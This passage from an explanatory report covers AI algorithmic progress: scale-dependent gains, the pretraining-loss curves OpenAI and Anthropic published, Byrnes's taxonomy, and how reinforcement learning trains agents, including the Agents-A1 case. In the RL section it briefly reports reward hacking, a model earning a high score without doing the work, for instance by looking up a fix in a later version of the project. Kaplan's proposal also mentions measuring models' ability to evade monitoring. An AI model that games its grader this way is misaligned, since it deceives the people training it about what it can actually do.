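An improvement is scale-dependent if its benefit grows with training compute. The team identified one other scale-dependent improvement, a change in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more text. Advice from 2020 was to put most extra compute into a bigger model. Research in 2022 on a model called Chinchilla showed that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. This change makes little difference in small training runs and a lot in large ones. Replacing some of a transformer's components, by contrast, hardly changed how quickly it improved with more compute.

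The estimated gains at the compute levels of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, are:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total (by logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. By this count, 88% of the progress came from the two scale-dependent changes. A post on an earlier version of the paper, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, gives 91% at 2025 compute levels. The remaining 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000 could come from better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations, or error in the extrapolation.

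That error could be large. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips, and the largest models had 29 million parameters. Anson Ho of Epoch AI broadly accepts the argument but describes an earlier version as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". If the gap between the two exponents changes by 25% in either direction, with the curves held fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the estimated total gain of 3,360-fold could fall to 485-fold or rise to 35,860-fold. The team also warns that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the progress in every case the team tried, so their leading role is more certain than the size of the gain.

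The two experiments reached different results, but both can be right because they addressed different questions. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on a fixed type of text, where a better training corpus makes only a modest difference, and the period they studied includes the switch to the transformer. Patel and Han measured a model's benchmark scores, which depend heavily on its training data.

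### Why small experiments can miss a good design

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) illustrates the problem with invented numbers. In his example, a mixture of experts is 1.1 times as compute-efficient as an ordinary (dense) transformer at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A university group that tested it at the smaller size would save about 9% of its compute, and might reasonably decide that the extra engineering wasn't worth it or miss the saving in the noise between runs. At the larger size, the mixture would match a 10²⁵-FLOP dense model with a quarter of the compute.

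In practice, the advantage of mixtures of experts over dense networks does seem to grow with scale. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) trained more than 300 models and found that it grows as a power law with compute. Its largest test, a model with 17.5 billion parameters, was more than seven times as efficient as its dense equivalent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites another study that put the advantage at 20-fold at only 10²⁰ FLOP. The two studies differ on the size of the gain, but both find that it grows. Gundlach and colleagues treated it as a constant twofold gain, so they may have understated both the value of design and its dependence on scale.

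Noise can hide a design's benefit even if that benefit doesn't grow. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, used 64 training runs to compare designs, including the Canon layer, which lets each token draw directly on the three tokens before it. An earlier study compared designs in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of text, and most of the differences disappeared once each model was carefully tuned. Training one such model takes roughly 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 80 times the largest budget in Patel and Han's experiment.

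In training runs with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, a transformer with Canon layers matched the best final score of an ordinary one on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, after about 30% fewer tokens. That is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.4. Each run of that size costs about $100,000, so public comparisons at this scale are rare.

Data mattered more than Canon layers. In Nvidia's runs of the same size, its Nemotron-CC corpus raised average benchmark scores by 3 points over one well-known alternative and 7 points over another. Canon layers added 0.8 points on a similar average. Careful tuning also mattered, since Allen-Zhu's ordinary transformer scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's on the same data and budget.

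Data may not keep its lead at 10²⁵ FLOP or more. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters most for small models, which can store little of their training data, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering helped at low compute but became less useful as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. If that holds for frontier models, the gap between 12.0 and 3.7 overstates the importance of data at that scale.

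Patel and Han think the main achievement of work on model recipes was to make very large runs possible, but their method can't measure this either. As runs grow, gradients can explode, memory can run out and training can become too slow to finish. A fix for one of these problems may save no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP, yet a run at 10²⁵ might fail without it.

### When "design or scale" is a false choice

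Suppose a laboratory adopts mixture of experts when its runs use 10²² FLOP, then scales up to 10²⁵ without changing the design again. If the benefit grows smoothly between Davidson's two figures, it rises from about 1.8-fold to 4-fold. The extra 2.2-fold needed both the design and the added compute, like the 18 points in the earlier worked example, so it can't be credited to either alone.

The apparent rate of progress also depends on which older design is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers, all with the same mixture of experts. Although the algorithm never changes, efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to a dense transformer if the mixture's advantage over it is fixed at twofold.

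Forethought used an earlier version of the MIT team's figures to calculate that efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with compute growing as it actually did, but would have improved only 155-fold if every run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and about every 13 months in the second. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer itself.

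*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough compute to use them. Once compute runs short, a laboratory would gain nothing from further algorithmic improvements until it bought more chips. In that case, a formula that multiplies algorithms by compute would misstate how much each contributed to progress.

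The same problem affects the finding of Mertens and colleagues that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. They estimated that progress shared by all developers between early 2023 and late 2024 was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, far less than the growth in the top model's compute. Their formula assumes that every model gets the same return on extra compute, so if a new design raised that return, the fit would attribute much of the benefit to compute. The effect of design is clearer below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold.

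The bias shrinks if developers compare recipes often. In another example with invented numbers, Davidson imagines a company that trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the 2025 recipe would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, the gain is 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company can use the 2026 recipe to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 recipe would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold. The two answers are close because compute only tripled between the 2025 and 2026 models, whereas it grew by a factor of millions over the decade that Epoch studied.

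### Byrnes's breakdown

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who has no experience of training language models, tried to list everything that people call algorithmic progress. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, sorts it into five kinds:

| Kind | Example | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Network layout, optimizer | Less than 10-fold since 2018, apart from the transformer itself |
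| Longer context | Compressed attention caches | Important, hard to quantify |
| Tuning for particular hardware | Faster attention code | Useful, but with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written examples, text from stronger models | Important, hard to quantify |
| New abilities | RL for reasoning, images, tools | Not well described as efficiency |

The first estimate is about 30% a year, close to the 24% that Patel and Han later measured for recipes. As a check, Byrnes used nanochat, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost about $73, roughly 600 times less than the $43,000 or so it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes roughly splits this drop into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from tuning and 8-fold from data. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so they show that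 the account is possible but don't confirm it.

Byrnes also thinks some large estimates of efficiency gains include the same gain twice. In 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, buys more chips, and falls to 40% because the chips now spend more time exchanging data. If its engineers then get back to 60%, they could fairly call that a 1.5-fold gain. But an outsider who had already counted the extra chips at 60% would count the gain twice by adding it.

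An early draft of Byrnes's article allowed for a gain of up to 20-fold from hardware tuning. One commenter replied that large training runs had used between 30% and 55% of their chips' peak speed since 2019, with no strong trend, and Byrnes accepted the point and revised the article. The same commenter listed 15 techniques in recent open models that the MIT team had not tested, including an optimizer called Muon that may be worth about twofold. A member of the team replied that the paper deliberately covers only 2012 to mid-2023.

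Another reader argued that RL belongs under efficiency, because a small model with RL can match a much larger base model on benchmarks. This is a reasonable objection to the fifth category. RL also makes it hard to separate data from algorithms, because the method needs practice tasks that would be worth little without it.

It can be hard to tell from public information whether a gain came from better algorithms or better training data. For example, DeepMind's Gopher models from 2021 matched two open model families from 2023 on a test of commonsense reasoning while using about a tenth of the compute. One commenter saw this as evidence for better algorithms that DeepMind had not described, but Byrnes pointed out that DeepMind had also trained on about 20 times as much text from books.

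### What this says about agents

Pretraining results help explain why base models became good enough to build agents on, but they explain much less about why agents improved so quickly from 2024 onwards. The MIT study stops in 2023 and excludes RL and scaffolds, and Patel and Han note that many of the gains of the past two years came from RL. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. The MIT paper cites an estimate that they improved performance about as much as ten times more pretraining compute would have, though they cost more to run.

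Estimates that include later training are much higher than those that don't:

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Data and recipes, 2019–2025, small runs | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Mostly design, 2012–2023, extrapolated to large runs | 2.1-fold |
| Epoch AI's 2024 study | Pretraining, 2012–2023, published models | About 3-fold |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) | All training, 2023–2025, most efficient models | 16- to 60-fold |

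The last row isn't directly comparable with the others. MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, tracks the models that reach a given level of capability with the least compute. These models are often catching up with a stronger one. A developer can train a small model on a larger one's outputs, and most estimates don't count the compute used to train the larger one. Ho's own best guess, including later training, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold.

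Standard tests of base models can also miss the skills an agent needs. In Allen-Zhu's experiments, linear-attention models with Canon layers beat transformers on the usual benchmarks, but they couldn't reliably find a person's birth year in a few short statements mixed with 500 tokens of unrelated text. Agents constantly need to find details like this. The transformers did better at finding the birth year, but no model of either kind reliably beat guessing on questions that required connecting two statements without written reasoning.

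It's also unclear whether the largest gains from RL depend on scale. Forethought expects that they do, since RL works badly on models too weak to succeed even occasionally, but it finds no experiment that measures the gain across a wide range of compute. Even for pretraining, the largest public experiments are far smaller than a frontier run, so the loss curves that laboratories have published from their own runs are valuable.

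## What do the laboratories' pretraining-loss curves show?

OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 of its base models on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, although the finished models became far more capable, so most of the gain in those years came after pretraining. In 2026 the loss began to fall quickly. The curves don't show whether bigger runs, better data or redesigned networks caused that fall, because OpenAI didn't publish the compute used to train each model and Anthropic has given only an upper limit for most of its recent ones.

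### What the numbers mean

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigns to "chocolate" as the next token. Do the same for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

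Raising e to the power of minus the loss gives the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigned to the correct next tokens. This is about 40% at a loss of 0.904 and about 47% at a loss of 0.76. A few badly predicted tokens can pull the geometric mean far below the ordinary average. If a model gives four correct tokens probabilities of 90%, 90%, 50% and 5%, the ordinary average is 59%, but the loss is 0.97 and the geometric mean is 38%. Doubling the 5% to 10% lowers the loss by 0.17, while raising one of the 90% probabilities to 99% lowers it by only 0.02. Most of the room for improvement is therefore in the hard tokens. In a program, those are more likely to be the places where the programmer chose what to do next than the closing brackets.

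A gain from 40% to 47% is also larger than it looks, because it compounds with every token. Over 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the actual text about 1.8 million times as much probability as a model with a loss of 0.904.

| OpenAI base model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
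| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the figures for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the mathematics model. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reports the 0.732 figure in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026).

### Better models with the same loss

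Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning (RL), so the difference in capability between finished models with the same loss shows how much came after pretraining. Kaplan's article makes this comparison using AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. The losses and AECI scores below come from a Japanese summary of the article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), and the last column lists Epoch AI's public ECI scores.

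| Model | Loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 142 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, which suggests that OpenAI built them on the same base model or very similar ones. Yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher on AECI. o3 scores another 6.5 points higher, although its loss is only 0.002 lower. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Unlike o1 and o3, GPT-4.5 is not a reasoning model.

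The Claude models follow the same pattern. The largest gain came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model. Anthropic calculates AECI itself, but its scores are within about two points of the public index for every model in the table. (Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the common name for Anthropic's October 2024 update of 3.5.)

These comparisons don't separate the effect of RL from the effects of its data or of extra inference compute, and they can't rule out small changes to the base model that don't show up in the loss.

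Over a longer period, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss also hardly differs between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart, although their ECI scores are 126 and 153. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception.

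That is probably right about the gain in capability, but pretraining research can advance while the loss stays flat. A laboratory can use better methods to reach the same loss with less compute or a smaller network, and a loss chart won't show the saving. OpenAI had a reason to do this, since a base model that takes less compute to run also reduces the compute needed for RL and long chains of thought. The outside estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 fits this explanation.

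### Ivanov's regression

Pairs of models make a small sample. Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, took 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each base model himself and fitted a linear formula:

ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

Here c is the number of points that models gain each year at a fixed loss. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so models at a fixed loss improved 52% as fast (95% interval 35% to 75%). The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores.

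So roughly half of the recent progress in open-weight models came without better prediction by the base model. The release date stands in for everything else that improved over time, including RL, longer reasoning and training on the outputs of stronger models. Newer models also tend to have lower losses, so the two effects are hard to separate with only 19 models. When Ivanov restricted the sample to one laboratory, the estimate moved more, though 52% stayed within the error bars. He is unsure whether the result carries over to closed models.

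OpenAI's data allow a rough check. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses. GPT-5.5 came out 14 months later and scores 21 points higher on the ECI, a gain of 18 points a year at a fixed loss. That is far above 6.9, but it includes the one-time gain from adding reasoning, which all of Ivanov's models already had. Subtracting the 13.6-point gain from GPT-4o to o1, as an estimate of the effect of reasoning, leaves 7.4 points, or about 6.5 a year. The close match may be partly luck, since reasoning might have been worth more or less to GPT-4.5 than to GPT-4o.

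### The return of pretraining in 2026

METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's curve, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.904 to 0.76 would take six and a half years at the first rate and eleven months at the second.

The first line averages over an uneven history. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4 (March 2023), then stayed almost level until 2026, except for GPT-4.5. So OpenAI has made a step of this size before, and the break looks even sharper when compared with the plateau just before it. The second line covers only nine months, so a few more models could change its slope a lot.

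Most of the fall in loss is very recent. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was still about level with GPT-4.5, but the unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November. OpenAI's ECI scores through July show no clear second speed-up, possibly because the models with much lower losses arrived too late to affect them.

Agents improved over the same months. *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two- to four-hour tasks unaided in March and 46% in October. OpenAI also credits RL for its 2026 models, so pretraining can't explain all of the improvement.

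Anthropic's curve starts with Claude 1 in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) says the November model has a much lower loss than earlier ones and a capability score well above that of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Loss and capability improved together here, unlike with the three Sonnets.

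Several explanations fit OpenAI's break:

- **Larger runs.** If OpenAI had held back pretraining compute after GPT-4.5, it had room to scale up again.
- **Better methods, found faster.** 虎嗅 reports that OpenAI credits Codex, its coding agent, with contributing to pretraining insights. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks that much of the acceleration in AI research consists of using compute more efficiently.
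- **A backlog.** While OpenAI concentrated on RL, it may have postponed pretraining research and left some of its growing stock of chips out of large pretraining runs. If it then used both at once, several years of ordinary progress would arrive in a few months.

If the backlog explanation is right, the curve should flatten once OpenAI has caught up. If AI assistance is speeding up research, the loss should keep falling quickly, at least until the text has little predictable structure left. Another year of data would help to distinguish the two explanations, but on current evidence either could be the main cause.

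### Doubts about the test data

OpenAI measures loss on a fixed set of its own code that it kept out of training. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, objects that recent models train with more emphasis on code. A model trained on more code will predict code better, even if it has improved much less at everything else. Raschka's article gives the objection some support, since he uses deciding how much code to include as his example of the unglamorous work behind pretraining gains.

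Ivanov computed the losses of the open-weight models he studied on web text, on code and on a miscellaneous mixture, all of it newer than the models' training data. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and which set he used barely changed his result. That makes Ord's concern less likely to overturn the general link between loss and capability. But Ivanov tested other companies' models, so OpenAI's curve might still have a different shape on ordinary prose. The difference between code and prose also matters less for coding agents, which need to be good at code.

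OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, so chance could account for some of the differences between neighbouring models. Mowshowitz suggests that the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, may also have distorted the results. GPT-4o's tokenizer has a larger vocabulary than GPT-4's, so it cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which carries more information and is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer needed 10% fewer tokens for the same code, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.91 / 0.9 = 1.01 instead of 0.91. If OpenAI made no correction for this, GPT-4o's base model was better than the chart suggests, and pretraining progress between 2023 and 2024 was a little less flat. The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 would be unaffected.

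Anthropic measures loss on its own code, so Kaplan warns against comparing its figures with OpenAI's directly. Only the slopes are comparable.

### Pachocki's case and Kaplan's reply

Pachocki argues that tracking these losses is the key to understanding AI progress, because a good predictor is also a good compressor. A token that the model expects with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store. A loss of 0.904 corresponds to 1.30 bits per token, and a loss of 0.76 to 1.10, so the model with the lower loss could compress the same code into a file about 16% smaller. To do so, it has to learn regularities that the other model misses. In his view, RL, tools and other later methods mostly make use of what the network learned in pretraining.

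He supports this by linking models' abilities to their loss. According to 虎嗅, OpenAI's models gained transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity once their loss fell below 0.8. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, where a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 50%. Overfeed.news reports that a model can't lower its loss by using longer chain-of-thought reasoning.

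However, OpenAI matched the abilities to the losses after seeing both. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which losses. The models with low losses also had more reinforcement learning than earlier ones, which could partly explain the thresholds.

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and says it can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to Pachocki's proposal that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models better. He argues that a loss limit misses gains from RL, that laboratories can shift the number through their choice of training mix or evaluation format, and that a cap would push them towards RL, which might be more dangerous. Ivanov gives an extreme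 example of the second problem, a model that never outputs the letter Z and so has an infinite loss on any text containing one, however capable it is. His regression is also relevant to the first problem, since it implies that capping the loss would at most halve the speed of progress, if open-weight results transfer.

Kaplan would track several measures instead: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

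Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less about the causes of past progress than their proposals suggest. Pachocki can accept that o1 beat GPT-4o with the same pretraining loss and still hold that RL drew out abilities the base model already had. Kaplan can accept that RL would have achieved much less with a weak base model. Applying the same RL to a 2023 base model and a 2026 one would show how much the gain from RL depends on the base model. Ivanov's formula can't show this, because it adds the effect of loss to the effect of time and so gives every base model the same gain from a year of post-training improvements.

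### Why a falling loss doesn't separate scale from design

The difficulty is clear once the formula that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small transformers includes a multiplier, E, for the quality of the design and data:

L − L₀ = A × (E × C)^(−α)

Here C is training compute and L₀ is the loss that no model can go below. Doubling E has the same effect as doubling C, as in the formula for time horizons.

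With their α of 0.093 for transformers, a fall in loss from 0.904 to 0.76 requires E × C to grow about 6.5-fold if L₀ is zero, and 37-fold if L₀ is 0.4. At OpenAI's 2026 rate, that fall takes eleven months, while the industry's training compute usually grows three- to fourfold a year. This gap is only tentative evidence for something beyond ordinary scaling, because α comes from tiny models trained on different text. If α were 0.15 for OpenAI's code, the low estimate would drop to 3.2-fold, which a normal year of compute growth would cover. Even a 6.5-fold increase in E × C could have come from 6.5 times the chips, or from a network twice as efficient and 3.2 times the chips.

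Published experiments on network design suggest that no single known change would be enough. Moonshot's hybrid attention lowered loss by about 0.02 on its own test text, and running layers twice saved 6.8–18% of training compute. These figures could understate the benefit of a design that helps more at larger scale, and OpenAI may have found something it has not published.

机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, says most of the Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used far less. This is hard to reconcile with the outside guess of around 10²⁷ for Claude Mythos, unless Mythos is an exception. It also suggests that Anthropic advanced without enormous runs, which fits METR's finding that faster compute growth did not cause the company's acceleration. But Anthropic's runs could have grown tenfold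 during the period and still stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP. McCandlish's statement also doesn't cover the unreleased November model, whose loss fell so sharply.

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models continued the line through the earlier ones, larger training runs would be the natural explanation for the gain. If they fell below it, training must have become more efficient per FLOP, and an ablation would still be needed to determine whether the gain came from the architecture, the optimizer or the training text.

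## How does reinforcement learning turn a text predictor into an agent?

A base model can predict text well without being a good agent. Laboratories close much of this gap with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model learns from its own scored attempts at tasks. Large-scale RL was a new step in training language models in 2024. The gains since then have depended heavily on compute and on the supply of practice tasks, so RL looks more like an extension of scaling than a departure from it.

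### One round of training

Reinforcement learning requires an environment in which the model can practise. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and RL startups for Epoch AI's newsletter, describe an environment as the actions available to the model plus the surroundings that determine what those actions do. A task adds a prompt and a grader. In a typical coding case, the environment is a copy of a software project with tools to edit and run it, the prompt is a request to fix a bug, and the grader runs the project's tests. Other environments imitate Excel, a Bloomberg terminal or Airbnb's website. On the Airbnb imitation, the task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates.

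Training repeats four steps:

1. The model attempts the same task several times, starting each time from a fresh copy of the environment. It samples its tokens at random, so the attempts differ.
2. During each attempt, software runs the model's tool calls and returns the real results.
3. The grader scores every attempt.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

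The basic formula for step 4 is the policy gradient:

g = (1/G) × Σ Aᵢ × ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

Here x is the task, G is the number of attempts, and yᵢ is everything the model itself output in attempt i. π(yᵢ | x) is the probability the model gives to that output, and ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. The reward rᵢ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and r̄ is the average reward over the G attempts. The advantage Aᵢ is how much better attempt i did than the average. The algorithm multiplies g by a small number, the learning rate, and adds the result to the parameters.

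Suppose the model makes four attempts at a bug fix and only the third passes. The average reward is 0.25, so the third attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others has −0.25:

g = ¼ × [0.75 × ∇ log π(y₃) − 0.25 × (∇ log π(y₁) + ∇ log π(y₂) + ∇ log π(y₄))]

Suppose a model can produce only these four attempts. It has one parameter for each, starts with all four equally likely, and turns parameters into probabilities with softmax, the formula language models use for tokens. With a learning rate of 1, the update raises the parameter for the third attempt, the successful one, by 0.19 and lowers the others by 0.06 each. The probability of the successful attempt rises from 25% to 30%. In a real model, all outputs share the same billions of parameters, so an update also changes what the model does on other tasks.

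If all four attempts fail or all four pass, every score equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model passes at least 2–3% of the time. At a 2% pass rate, a group of 8 attempts has only a 15% chance of containing at least one success, and a group of 64 has a 73% chance.

### Why long tasks teach so little

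When the only feedback is a pass-or-fail grade, reinforcement learning on long tasks gives a model far less information per token than pretraining does. Toby Ord estimates the gap in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, each token of text shows the model what the right prediction was, which Ord estimates provides about 3 bits of new information for most of the run. A pass-or-fail grade provides at most 1 bit for the whole task. He guesses that OpenAI's o3 output about a million tokens on a METR task that takes people an hour and a half. Training on such tasks would therefore yield less than one bit per million tokens, on the order of a millionth of the pretraining rate.

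A pass/fail grade carries at most one bit of information, and only when the agent succeeds half the time. At a 99% success rate, it carries about 0.08 bits, so making a fairly reliable agent very reliable takes many more attempts.

Ord warns against reading too much into these figures. They give the maximum a model could learn, not the amount it does learn. Knowing whether a task succeeded is also more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. But RL becomes less efficient relative to pretraining as tasks get longer. If the gap were a constant factor, RL would need more compute for the same result, but each doubling of compute would still help as much as before.

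Training also has to identify which actions led to the grade. Suppose an attempt with 200 tool calls fails because of a mistake in the twelfth. The formula gives every token the same negative advantage, including those in the 199 sensible calls. With enough attempts, the mistake will appear more often in failures than in successes, while the sensible calls will appear about equally often in both. This takes a lot of attempts.

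Laboratories can start training on shorter or easier tasks. Barber and Denain describe a mixture of tasks in which the model passes some 30% of the time, some 5% and some never. As the model improves, it becomes able to pass tasks it always failed before, and developers might discard a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. Another method starts the model partway through a solution, so it has fewer steps left to get right.

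Partial scores also help. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, software, web and app tasks. Rewarding models on at least three checkable signals per attempt helped as much as making 1.4 to 2.1 times as many attempts with a single final grade. This reduction in attempts is useful but tiny compared with Ord's factor of a million.

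More varied practice helped much more. He and colleagues measured error as the negative logarithm of the success rate and fitted separate curves for the number of environments, tasks and attempts per task. For an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code, their exponents imply that doubling the number of environments removes about 25% of the reducible error, doubling the number of tasks about 17%, and doubling the attempts per task about 7%. With few environments, extra tasks hardly helped. Outside mathematics and code, most of the benefit came from new environments, such as an unfamiliar repository or website. He and colleagues are confident in the ordering but not in the exact exponents, which varied between models and subjects.

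This helps explain why laboratories buy environments in bulk. SemiAnalysis reports that a copy of a website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them to develop ChatGPT Agent. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a single task costs $200 to $2,000, and they cite one estimate that training on it uses about $2,400 of compute. A bad task therefore wastes more money on compute than it cost to make. The interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the work, for example by looking up the fix in a later version of the project.

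### A documented case: Agents-A1

The companies with the strongest agents publish little about their RL. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory describes the training of a smaller agent, Agents-A1, in *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026). Agents-A1 began as Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters that could already use tools fairly well.

The team first trained the model to imitate about 100,000 recorded runs, mostly of agents at work. Stronger models had produced many of the runs, which averaged 45,000 tokens each and totaled about 4.5 billion.

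Next the team trained specialists. They trained the search specialist by imitation and then with RL on about 2,000 questions, chosen because an earlier version had answered them correctly in some but not all of five attempts. For each update, the model made eight attempts at each of 32 questions, with up to 300 tool calls per attempt. A language model judged the answers, and the reward fell if the agent repeated searches or went on too long.

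The specialist tool-use model trained repeatedly on only 64 hard tasks. Failed attempts earned partial credit for each checklist item they satisfied, so near misses earned more than attempts that were far off. Successful attempts got no partial credit because they had already satisfied the whole checklist.

Finally, the team merged the specialists into one model by distillation. The model made its own attempts at tasks in each subject, and training moved its token probabilities towards those of the specialist for that subject.

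| Test | Qwen3.5 at the start | After imitation | Finished Agents-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 59.8 | 95.2 | 96.0 |
| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 61.0 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| MLE-Bench-Lite (machine-learning competitions) | 24.2 | 39.4 | 43.9 |
| FrontierScience-Research (research-level science) | 2.5 | 31.7 | 40.0 |
| IFBench (following detailed instructions) | 70.2 | 68.7 | 80.6 |

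Imitation produced most of the gains on the agent tasks. The search specialist, which had RL, scored 95.1 on GAIA, no better than the general model before any RL. The science specialist had no RL and scored 54.3 on FrontierScience-Research, well above the finished model. RL helped most clearly with instruction following, where it raised the specialist's IFBench score from 68.7 to 82.0. The tool-use specialist's score on τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service tasks, rose more, from 32.5 to 82.5, but much of that gain may come from the test setup. Alibaba's official score for the starting model is 81.2, which the team could not reproduce.

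Agents-A1 beat the trillion-parameter models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on several tests, but on some of the science tests it had tools and they didn't. On MLE-Bench-Lite, which requires hours of sustained engineering, it scored 43.9, while they scored 62.1 and 63.6.

Agents-A1 became a much better agent without a change in architecture. But copying a stronger model works only if one exists, so a frontier lab has to get new abilities some other way. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can produce them.

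### Does RL add ability or draw it out?

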